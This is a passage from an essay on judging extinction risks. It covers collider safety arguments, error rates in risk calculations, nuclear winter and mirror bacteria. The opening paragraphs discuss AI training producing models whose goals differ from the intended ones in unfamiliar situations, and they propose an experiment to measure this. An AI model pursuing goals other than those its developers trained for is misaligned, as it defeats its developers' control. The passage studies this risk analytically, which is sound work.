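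Evolution and AI training do share the cause that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on. A process that rewards behaviour can't distinguish between motives that produce the same behaviour in training. The difference that Barnett and colleagues point to is also real, and it should give developers much more control over behaviour in familiar situations than evolution had. It is less clear that it helps in unfamiliar ones, because although adjusting every parameter is a more precise way to get the right output during training, developers still choose the outputs and not the motives.

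The comparison with upbringing has to meet the same standard. A child and a model both learn through changes to the network that controls their behaviour. But a child's brain is already disposed to care what other people think, and we don't know how much of a moral upbringing depends on that. Medieval Europe also shows a gap between belief and conduct. The Church condemned lending at interest, and merchants who professed its teaching disguised interest as currency exchange fees.

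Both sides also compare AI to things that have never existed. Yudkowsky and Soares say that fully grown dragons would be dangerous however quickly they grew. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether the speed of their growth would matter. They then compare AI to humans made more intelligent by genetic engineering over many generations, which nobody has done either, and say that people would have time to notice and correct problems. These comparisons can explain each side's reasoning, but they are not observations.

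The history of evolution shows that a process which selects for one thing can produce minds that pursue another, as people do when they use contraception. But it is only one case, so it can't show how often such a process produces a mind with human-level intelligence and the wrong goals. One case is too little evidence to call the right goals "vanishingly unlikely", just as a happy childhood is too little evidence for the opposite conclusion.

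Researchers could collect a larger sample by training a thousand small models, each towards a chosen goal, and counting how many pursue something else in situations that never came up in training. By varying model size and training method, they could see whether the proportion rises or falls as models become more capable. This would provide a base rate for small models, which neither natural history nor human childhood can supply. Applying that rate to superintelligence would still be an extrapolation, and it would require some reason to think that the large case follows the same rules as the small ones, as astronomers have for asteroids.

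## Scientific calculations and the chance that they are wrong

Astronomers can estimate how often very large asteroids hit the Earth because they know the physical laws that govern how asteroids move. Physicists have also used known laws to calculate whether an experiment they were about to run would destroy the planet. Calculation comes closest to settling a claim about extinction in these cases, and most of the remaining doubt is about whether the calculation is right.

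### Setting fire to the air

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb wondered whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which might heat more air and make more nitrogen fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. They tested the bomb in July 1945, and in August 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote a report explaining why such a reaction should not spread.

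The three physicists compared the rate at which hot air gains energy from fusion with the rate at which it loses energy through radiation that its electrons give off and that escapes. A fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nuclei would fuse whenever they collided hard enough, and that each fusion would release about as much energy as it could. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest, a factor of about 1.6, at temperatures far beyond the reach of any bomb then planned. The report's abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, puts the size of bomb required to reach them at more than 1,000 cubic metres.

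An argument like this doesn't need accurate inputs, because its assumptions all overstate the danger. If nitrogen fuses less readily than the physicists assumed, the safety margin is wider. But the argument covers only the kind of burning they considered. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that they mentioned a "distant probability" of some more complicated way of burning and wanted further work.

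Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, would apparently proceed only if the chance of catastrophe was less than three in a million. The figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, which Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* retells. Kent could find no probability in the 1946 report, nor anything from which to derive one. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the original problem, about the figure. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Converting the safety margin of 1.6 into a probability would require an estimate of the chance that the three physicists had overlooked something, which could not be derived from their equations.

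### What the Moon has survived

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. After press reports that it might destroy the Earth, the laboratory's director asked four physicists to investigate, as Eric Johnson's *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts. They considered three possible disasters. The collider might create a black hole. It might tip empty space into a lower energy state, a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Or it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A dangerous strangelet would absorb nearby nuclei and grow until it had converted the whole planet.

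*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, lists four conditions that would all have to hold for a strangelet to be dangerous. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, and lumps small enough for a collider to make would have to last for some time. The collisions would have to produce such lumps, and the lumps would have to carry a negative charge, because ordinary nuclei would repel positive ones. The four physicists gave theoretical reasons to doubt each condition, and thought those reasons were enough to rule out the danger.

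They also used evidence from natural collisions. Cosmic rays (fast particles from space) include heavy nuclei, and the Moon has no atmosphere to stop them. Energetic iron nuclei strike iron nuclei on its surface about 60 billion times a second, or about 10²⁸ times in five billion years. RHIC was expected to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. If collisions of this kind made dangerous strangelets even very rarely, the Moon would have turned into strange matter long ago.

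The comparison with cosmic rays is imperfect. RHIC collides gold at higher energies, and cosmic rays contain only about one nucleus as heavy as gold for every 100,000 of iron. Debris from a cosmic ray hitting the Moon also keeps moving fast, so a strangelet might break up before it came to rest, whereas RHIC's head-on collisions could leave one almost stationary.

Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, of the European laboratory CERN, tried to avoid this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space and produce some slow debris. Strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas clouds that form stars. A star that turned into strange matter would look like a supernova, and astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so dangerous strangelets must be extremely rare. The argument fails if strangelets last long enough to do harm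 on Earth but decay before they reach a star.

Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, examined such loopholes and accepted that they do not affect the theoretical arguments. Jaffe and colleagues make the same point in their defence, arguing that an assumption which undermines the evidence from the Moon does not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. That is true, but the evidence from the Moon was meant to reassure people who doubted the theory, and it turned out to depend on theory as well.

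### A "safe" bound and 120 deaths

Dar and his colleagues calculated that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth during its ten years of operation was below 1 in 50 million, and called this a "safe and stringent upper bound". Kent multiplied this bound by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. The table shows the same calculation for the other bounds he discusses.

| Upper bound on the risk over ten years | Where it comes from | Expected deaths at the bound |
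|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | The Moon, most cautious assumptions, first version of the Brookhaven study | 600,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | The same, revised version | 60,000 |
| 1 in 50 million | Supernovae, Dar and colleagues | 120 |
| 1 in 50 billion | The Moon, least cautious assumptions, revised version | 0.12 |

The Brookhaven physicists wrote in the first version of their study that the bound of 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent argues that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people, and that a gamble with the same expected number of deaths is at least as bad. De Rújula called it absurd to multiply the probability of disaster by the number of deaths. But this is the same expected-loss calculation used earlier to find the threshold for acting, and calling it absurd gives no reason to exempt physicists from it.

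Dar and colleagues also wrote that their bound made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year periods. At a risk of 1 in 50 million per period, the expected number of catastrophes would be one, and the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be about 63%.

Kent later suggested how the Brookhaven physicists had gone wrong. On their most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were almost certain to cause a catastrophe, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its survival would be practically impossible. If the risk at RHIC were only 1 in 10,000, the expected number would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain catastrophe but is only weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000. By the 95% standard applied to the nuclear record in the previous section,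 the bound should have been about three times as high.

After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven physicists improved their calculation and removed the reassuring remarks. In the revised study they state that they rely on the theoretical arguments and do not try to decide what risk is acceptable. Kent thought this was an adequate scientific response but a poor public one. He understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly based on the first version, and Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to that version in April 2003.

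An upper bound is the largest risk that the evidence allows, so none of this shows that RHIC was dangerous. Kent stresses that the true risk could be zero and says that physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against strangelets convincing. A later search led by Jack Sandweiss, one of the four Brookhaven physicists, found no strangelet candidates, according to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008).

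To set a limit on acceptable extinction risk, Kent starts from British rules on nuclear waste, which require a risk below about one in a million a year for accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. If each life counts equally, a risk of killing everyone should be below about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven preferred an "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the risk of extinction by asteroid, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent replies that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year would not be excused by the fact that far more die of natural causes. He concedes that a full comparison should include the benefits of the research, which might justify a less strict limit.

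### The probability that the argument is wrong

Suppose a team of physicists did announce a risk of 10⁻¹⁵. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should adopt that number as it stands. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the probability we want is

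P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it does. The first term of the formula is 0.999 in a billion, and the second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The reader's total would barely change if the physicists refined their work and put the risk at one in a trillion, or even said that a disaster is impossible, which would only make P(X|A) zero.

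Allowing for the chance that a calculation is wrong matters only when the calculated risk is very small. If the report had put the risk at 10%, the same chance of a flaw would have left the reader's estimate at almost exactly 10%.

Critics could apply the formula to Ord and colleagues' own argument, which may also contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues reply that even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure should stand, the reader should still arrive at a probability of about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

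### How often arguments fail

An argument can fail in its background theory, in its model of the particular case, or in its arithmetic. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it from inside. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, tested in 1954, understood the theory, but their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

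Nobody has measured how often risk assessments fail, so Ord and colleagues use error rates from other work. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, and one statistical model suggests they would retract between 100 and 1,000 in every 100,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

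These rates are only a rough guide. A rounding error seldom overturns a conclusion, and physicists checking whether the Earth will survive should take more care than people writing ordinary papers. On the other hand, retraction rates miss errors that nobody notices. Particle physicists also make simple mistakes when a lot is at stake. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how a magnet unit for CERN's next collider blew apart during a test in 2007. The director of the laboratory that built it was dumbfounded that its designers and four engineering reviews had all missed a simple balance of forces.

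Longer arguments are also more likely to contain an error. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the supernova argument of Dar and his colleagues. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the bound of 1 in 50 million. A chance of 1 in 1,000 is therefore a reasonable guess for a careful argument of that kind, although nobody could rule out a figure ten times higher or lower.

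### Several arguments instead of one

The best protection against a flawed argument is another argument that doesn't share its flaws. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and the failures are independent, both will fail one time in a million. If the chance of disaster when both fail is still 1 in 1,000, the second half of the formula shrinks from one in a million to one in a billion. But if both arguments rely on an assumption with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, they will fail together about one time in 10,000, and most of the benefit disappears. Kent warned that the theory of strangelets and the evidence from cosmic rays overlap in this way because they depend on similar physics.

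Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations and testing a method on smaller, more common events. They suggest dividing the experts into a blue team that tries to assess the risk objectively and a red team that tries to show that the danger is real. The teams would criticise each other over several rounds.

CERN's work on black holes shows why several arguments are needed and what they can achieve. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 theorists found that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN was then building near Geneva, might make one if space has extra dimensions. CERN reported in 2003 that such black holes would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation. Nobody has observed this radiation, and in 2004 a respected expert questioned the theory behind it.

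In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a study with three arguments that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would not destroy the Earth. First, several different theories all imply that such black holes would evaporate rapidly. Second, if those theories are wrong, a stable black hole would still have to lose its electric charge to be dangerous, because cosmic rays would already have made charged ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. Our present understanding of physics suggests that a black hole unable to evaporate could not lose its charge either. Third, if that is also wrong, a neutral black hole would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet has left, or grow fast enough to have destroyed dense objects such as white dwarfs, the remnants of burnt-out stars. Astronomers can see white dwarfs that have survived far longer than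 such fast growth would allow.

Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, lists the evaporation argument among those that CERN abandoned. It would be fairer to say that CERN stopped relying on it alone, because Giddings and Mangano kept it as their first argument for safety. Johnson makes a better point about their last argument, which relies on eight white dwarfs. They cite a single 2007 paper for five of these stars, so if that paper were wrong, the argument would rest on only three.

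The LHC has run for years without noticeable harm, but this offers only limited reassurance, because a slow disaster could have begun without anyone noticing yet. By Giddings and Mangano's own analysis, a stable black hole might take 300,000 years to destroy the Earth if there is only one extra dimension. The only evidence against that possibility comes from the white dwarfs.

### The disaster nobody could observe

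Jaffe and colleagues put the chance that RHIC would make empty space collapse into a lower energy state below 2 × 10⁻³⁶, because about 10⁴⁷ comparable natural collisions had not caused a collapse in the part of the universe that could have affected us. This estimate has a different problem. We could not have observed such a collapse, because it would have left no observers, and the same bias is behind the anthropic shadow.

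For black holes and strangelets, the problem is easily avoided by looking at objects whose destruction we would have survived. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* points out that none of the other planets in the solar system has collapsed in 4.6 billion years, and that astronomers can see many very old stars. A collapse of empty space would arrive at the speed of light, so we could never see it destroy something else first. For that case, Tegmark and Bostrom rely on the argument from the Earth's late formation described in the previous section. At 99.9% confidence, that argument limits such events to about one in a billion years at any given place. They then use the Brookhaven study's claim that natural collisions would cause these disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would, which puts the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year.

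Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the argument contains a fundamental error. An asteroid or a strangelet can't destroy a planet before it forms, so planets that formed late are no more likely to have been destroyed beforehand, and we can't infer the rate of such disasters from the Earth's age. This objection is correct for most of the disasters on Tegmark and Bostrom's list. It is weaker for the collapse of empty space, the case for which they most needed the argument, because that would have ruined a region whether or not any planets had formed there.

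Kent also disputes the factor of 1,000. On the Brookhaven study's most cautious assumptions, the factor is only 10, which would raise the limit to one in 10 billion a year, or nearly one expected death a year in today's population. Ord and colleagues cite the selection effect as a flaw that went unnoticed for RHIC's first five years, until Tegmark and Bostrom fixed it. Ord and colleagues warn that the fix could itself be flawed, but they don't discuss Kent's objection to it.

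### Judging a calculation from outside

Few people, judges included, can check 30 steps of particle physics. Opponents of the LHC sued in the United States, but in 2008 a federal court in Hawaii dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding who was right. Johnson, a law professor, thinks courts should be able to decide such cases. He proposes that judges examine how likely the experts are to be mistaken, rather than redo the physics.

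In his 2009 article he gives judges four things to consider. The theory behind a safety argument may be too new or too disputed to rely on. The work may depend on many assumptions, or on data that few people have checked. Groupthink and similar pressures may have misled the scientists. They may also have had something to gain from a particular answer. A judge could order a halt for any of these reasons, or a combination.

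Johnson finds grounds for suspicion under several of these headings. All five members of the group CERN set up in 2007 to assess the LHC's safety worked in CERN's own theory division. One of them, John Ellis, later called such reviews "a foregone conclusion", though he added that the community had a right to expect CERN to show that its arguments were valid. The conclusions also grew stronger from one document to the next. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". CERN's safety group then wrote that there was "no conceivable danger", and a CERN committee described the group's report as proof. According to a 2007 article in the *New Yorker*, CERN told its officials to say that the probability was zero rather than very small.

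These observations differ in strength as evidence. Almost everyone qualified to judge the LHC has some connection to CERN, so we would expect those connections whether or not the safety argument was sound, and they are almost no evidence either way. The changes in wording are better evidence because anyone can see them without knowing any physics, and they show that the later documents expressed more certainty than the original study. The changes of argument between 1999 and 2008 are ambiguous, because people who had already decided on the answer would replace each failed argument with a new one, and so would honest scientists trying to fill a gap they had found.

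Johnson also suggests comparing what experts say about their own experiment with what they say elsewhere. The physicist Lisa Randall wrote that the chance of a dangerous black hole at the LHC was too small to worry about. In the same book, she blamed the financial crisis on experts who had ignored unlikely events and had conflicts of interest. Johnson thinks her warning applies to physicists too. It does, but physicists can test many of their theories in repeated experiments, and economists usually can't. Randall could therefore reasonably trust physicists more than economists, provided that the safety argument relied on the well-tested parts of physics, which don't include Hawking radiation.

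An outsider can sometimes find a mistake in the calculation itself. Kent's 2003 paper, which pointed out errors in other people's risk figures, misstated the most cautious Brookhaven bound by a factor of two. Kent corrected the figure in 2015 and thanked Johnson for questioning it.

Johnson's method has to apply to both sides. A critic who predicts disaster may also rely on a new theory, depend on a handful of data or gain from the attention. Johnson takes no position on whether anyone should have stopped the LHC. His questions help a judge estimate P(not A), the probability that the safety argument is wrong, but not the probability of a disaster if it is wrong.

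### If the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues admit that P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. In their LHC example, if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think it overly bold to claim this without a substantial argument, and they want more work done before anyone relies on the safety report.

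The formula can't show whether 0.15% is too bold. In the earlier example, the report's figure was one in a billion and the chance of a flaw was 1 in 1,000. A reader who thinks the chance of disaster would be 1 in 10 if the report were flawed gets a total of about 1 in 10,000. A reader who puts that chance at one in a million gets about two in a billion. These totals differ by a factor of 50,000, even though the readers agree about the physics and about how often scientists make mistakes.

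We can make the guess less arbitrary. A flaw in a proof of safety is not evidence of danger, so P(X|not A) should be close to what we would have believed without the proof. For strangelets, that depends on how likely the four conditions are to hold together. We can also ask which flaws would matter. If astronomers had misjudged the age of one white dwarf, Giddings and Mangano would still have seven others, but an error in the theory of how black holes grow might undermine their whole third defence. And there should be some plausible way for the disaster to happen. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but as Ord and colleagues point out, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out.

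Defenders of the LHC used a version of the pencil example against their critics. One physicist joked that quantum mechanics allows a tiny chance that the collider will produce dragons that eat us. Johnson calls this a straw man, because the critics had described a specific mechanism, and theorists had written in published papers that its first step might occur.

Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed can raise or lower an alarming estimate. Suppose someone argues that there is a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, and a reader thinks the argument has a 50% chance of being sound. If she would otherwise have put the risk at 1%, her overall estimate is 5.5%. If she would otherwise have put it at 20%, because she worries about dangers that the argument leaves out, her overall estimate is 15%. When an argument concludes that doom is nearly certain, the correction will usually lower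 the estimate. If the argument puts extinction at 99%, and the reader thinks it has a 20% chance of being flawed and would otherwise say 10%, her overall estimate is about 81%.

Doubt about an argument can raise a tiny risk estimate a thousandfold, but the same doubt lowers a large estimate much less. If an argument puts the risk at 10%, a reader must think it more likely to be flawed than sound to get below 5%, even if she assumes there would be no risk if it were flawed. To get down to 0.1%, she would need to be at least 99% sure that it is flawed.

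## Two claims examined by specialists: nuclear winter and mirror bacteria

Physicists could check their fears about colliders against the Moon and old stars, but most claims that civilisation is at stake allow no such check. Specialists can still publish their reasoning, criticise each other's and test parts of it. They have done this for over forty years with nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would cool the Earth enough to cause famine far from the war. More recently they have begun to do it with mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Some biologists fear that people, animals and plants would have little defence against them.

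### From burning cities to famine

In the theory of nuclear winter, nuclear weapons ignite cities, and the fires merge into firestorms. Their heat carries some of the soot into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. There it blocks sunlight, so the land cools, less rain falls and crops fail. The soot has to get that high because rain soon washes it out of the air below. Particles last for days or weeks in the lower atmosphere but for years in the stratosphere, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a report by a committee of American scientists.

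Carlsmith's premises were either true or false, but most of these steps concern amounts. The soot that reaches the stratosphere is

area burned × fuel per square metre × share of the fuel that burns × soot per tonne burned × share of the soot that rises high enough

If each of the five factors could be anywhere from half to double its best guess, their product could be from 1/32 to 32 times the best guess. Some of the errors usually cancel out, but careful scientists can easily disagree by a factor of ten.

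Richard Turco and four colleagues, among them the astronomer Carl Sagan, published the first detailed calculation of nuclear winter in *Science* in December 1983. They found that a war using several thousand megatons of weapons could lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. Their model represented the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it left out the winds that would bring warmth from the oceans. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from a three-dimensional model that included those winds. It showed cooling so much milder that people called it a "nuclear autumn". Thompson and Schneider now thought the original apocalyptic conclusions very improbable, but warned that a smaller cooling could still ruin harvests.

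Two decades later a group around the climate scientist Alan Robock, which included Turco, revived the stronger claim. In newer models, which could simulate the upper atmosphere for years at a time, sunlight heated the soot and lifted it higher, so it stayed aloft much longer. The group estimated that 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs, exploded over Indian and Pakistani cities, would put about 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere and cool the world by a little over 1°C. For a war between the United States and Russia they assumed 150 million tonnes, which cooled the modelled world by 7 or 8°C.

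### Five million tonnes or a fifth of a million

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires themselves for the same war of 100 bombs. They calculated that only about 0.2 million tonnes of soot would reach the stratosphere, a twenty-fifth of the amount Robock's group used, and that the effect on climate would be slight. Robock's group replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled a suburban part of Atlanta, which contains far less fuel than a crowded Indian or Pakistani city. Reisner's group ran the fires again with more fuel and stood by their conclusion.

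A team at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, then found that the effect on climate depended on how much fuel covers each square metre of a city. With sparse fuel, the smoke stayed low and rain removed it within weeks. With dense fuel, enough smoke rose to cool the climate for about four years. This narrowed the dispute to how much wood, plastic and fabric a district contains, which surveyors can measure.

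Meanwhile, in 2021, Congress had asked for an independent review covering wars from small regional exchanges to large ones between major powers, but excluding radioactive fallout (Ross 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). The National Academies committee published its review in June 2025. It did no modelling and gave no temperatures or death tolls, so the review does not settle the disagreement between Robock and Reisner. The committee found the greatest uncertainty at the start of the causal chain, in the fires and their emissions, and at the end, in how societies would respond. It listed urban fuel among the subjects scientists know too little about.

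The committee also criticised the assumptions about targets. Many earlier studies had assumed wars with tens of thousands of warheads, more than exist today, and some had assumed that countries would fire their whole arsenals, when about half is more likely. The committee proposed four scenarios for future work, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. At the launch, it asked researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. That is good advice for estimating the effects of a typical nuclear war, but researchers still have to study the extreme cases to find out whether a nuclear war could end civilisation.

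*Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) states that nobody knows how much smoke a nuclear war would produce or how high it would rise, and concludes that there is no basis for assuming that present arsenals are small enough for most people to survive. This is right, but it does not support the higher figures either.

### Which links anyone has observed

Some links in the chain rest on events that people have watched, though usually on a much smaller scale.

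| Link | What people have observed | What rests on models or assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | The size of today's arsenals | How many weapons countries would use, and on what |
| Fires and soot | Firestorms in Hamburg and Hiroshima; wildfires | Modern cities hit by several weapons |
| Height | Wildfire smoke entering the stratosphere | Millions of tonnes of soot from cities |
| Cooling | Lower temperatures after volcanic eruptions | Many years of cooling by soot |
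| Harvests | Crop failures after the eruption of Tambora in 1815 | Worldwide shortages, trade and adaptation |

Volcanic eruptions provide the strongest support for nuclear winter. After Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, the world cooled by about half a degree Celsius, roughly as climate models predicted. But volcanic particles reflect sunlight and settle within a couple of years, while soot absorbs sunlight and rises, so researchers have to rely on models to estimate how its effects would differ.

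The evidence on how high smoke would rise is mixed. In January 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might rise high enough to damage harvests in southern Asia. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. The smoke darkened and cooled the Gulf region, but little of it reached the stratosphere, and the damage in Asia did not occur. Sagan later counted this among his mistakes. The fires were a fair test of his ability to predict how high smoke would rise, but a weak test of nuclear winter, because scattered wells don't burn like a city in a firestorm.

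Forest fires in western Canada in 2017 fit the theory better. Satellite data cited in Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* showed the smoke lifting itself through the stratosphere. Researchers estimated that the smoke weighed about 300,000 tonnes, but only about 2% of it was soot. The war that Robock's group imagined would put about 800 times as much soot into the stratosphere. The fires therefore confirmed that the lifting happens but did not show whether burning cities would supply that much soot.

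Much of the later research assumes that supply of soot. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) studies how damage to the ozone layer would affect people, using existing simulations that begin with 5 or 150 million tonnes of soot. Because it can show only what would follow if that much soot got high into the atmosphere, treating it as further confirmation of nuclear winter would count the same assumption twice.

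The last link depends mostly on how people respond. In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated that 150 million tonnes of soot could starve more than five billion people, assuming that countries would stop trading food and adapt only a little. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* argues that the outcome would depend heavily on adaptation, including foods that could replace failed crops, but notes that field trials under simulated nuclear winter conditions are still lacking. Even the estimate by Xia and colleagues would leave about three billion people alive. They describe a global catastrophe that might well bring down civilisation, but extinction would require further steps that their work does not show.

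### A warning from people who had wanted to build them

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. Molecules have to fit together to work, and Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, compares a mismatch to a left glove on a right hand in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, and ordinary bacteria could not evolve into one.

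In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a favourite. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026, MIT Technology Review), John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells who attended, recalls that everybody there thought the idea was cool. He also recalls that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room. Chemists had pointed out the danger in 1992, but biologists had not taken it seriously because the technology seemed remote.

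Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began investigating mirror bacteria with money from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Carlsmith wrote his report. In February 2022 he described his worry to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping Relman would find a mistake in it. Relman couldn't, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists he consulted. Over the next two years a growing group asked experts in several fields to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would be an existential threat.

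The group made its case public in December 2024. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), a *Science* article with 38 authors, summarised it, and a 299-page technical report by 24 authors set it out in full. The authors included experts in synthetic biology, immunology, ecology and biosecurity. Some had had the long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria, and Adamala had shared a 2019 grant to work towards it.

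The specialists argue that a mirror bacterium would find less food than an ordinary one but have far fewer natural enemies. The viruses that infect bacteria could not infect it, and many predators could not digest it. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it. If it escaped from a laboratory and established itself, nobody could treat the soil and the seas, so it could keep infecting people, animals and plants.

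Adamala and colleagues wrote that mirror bacteria would "likely" evade many immune defences. For the worst case, they wrote only that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They gave no probability, and Michael Kay, a co-author, said there was not enough information for a definitive estimate, according to IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*. In Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025), Jack Szostak, another co-author, is "absolutely 100 percent sure" that mirror bacteria would resist ordinary viruses. But that is one premise, the one chemistry supports best, and it does not settle whether the bacteria would find enough to eat.

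"Cannot rule out" is a low standard, and many things that will never happen would also meet it. The group asked for a correspondingly modest precaution, that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe. They argued that little would be lost, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules in other ways. They also expected the technology to be at least a decade away. Society could therefore act before the danger existed, which makes the evidence dilemma less severe than the one policymakers face with AI.

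### Births, deaths and a softened abstract

The most detailed challenge came in 2026 from the ecological modellers Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues, in *Ecological constraints to mirror life*. They argued that the food ordinary life produces would have the wrong handedness for mirror bacteria, and that established microbes would outcompete them. In the May abstract, they called the widespread establishment of mirror bacteria "highly unlikely".

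In July, six of the technical report's authors replied in *Comment on "Ecological constraints to mirror life"* (Agashe, Binder and colleagues, 2026). They pointed out that many of the models gave mirror bacteria the same death rate as ordinary ones, although the worry is that fewer of them would die. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the ordinary bacteria in a pond grow by 10% a day and lose 10% a day, so their numbers stay level. A mirror strain, short of food, grows by only 6%. It dies out if it also loses 10%, but spreads if it loses only 4% because nothing infects or eats it.

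The modellers, Pla-Mauri and colleagues, accept this rule. Their supplement says that a mirror strain could win if its lower death rate outweighed its slower growth. They think this would happen mainly where something has already disturbed the natural community. Agashe and colleagues answer that viruses, predators and rival microbes are leading causes of death for bacteria in many ordinary places, such as surface waters and living soil. The two groups therefore disagree about what usually kills bacteria, which ecologists can study without creating anything dangerous.

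By the end of June, the abstract of *Ecological constraints to mirror life* no longer included the words "highly unlikely" and said only that mirror life "might face severe limitations". Agashe and colleagues were glad that the revision took account of some of their earlier comments, but complained that "highly unlikely" was still in a table caption. The criticism had at least changed the modellers' wording. The models remain useful because they show which conditions would keep mirror bacteria out.

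The modellers also argued that organisms with alternative biochemistry might be unable to survive alongside existing life, since nobody has found a hidden population of them. Agashe and colleagues reply that evolution had no route to mirror life. If so, we would find none whether or not it could survive, so its absence is almost no evidence about what would happen if people made some.

### Testing a microbe that nobody should make

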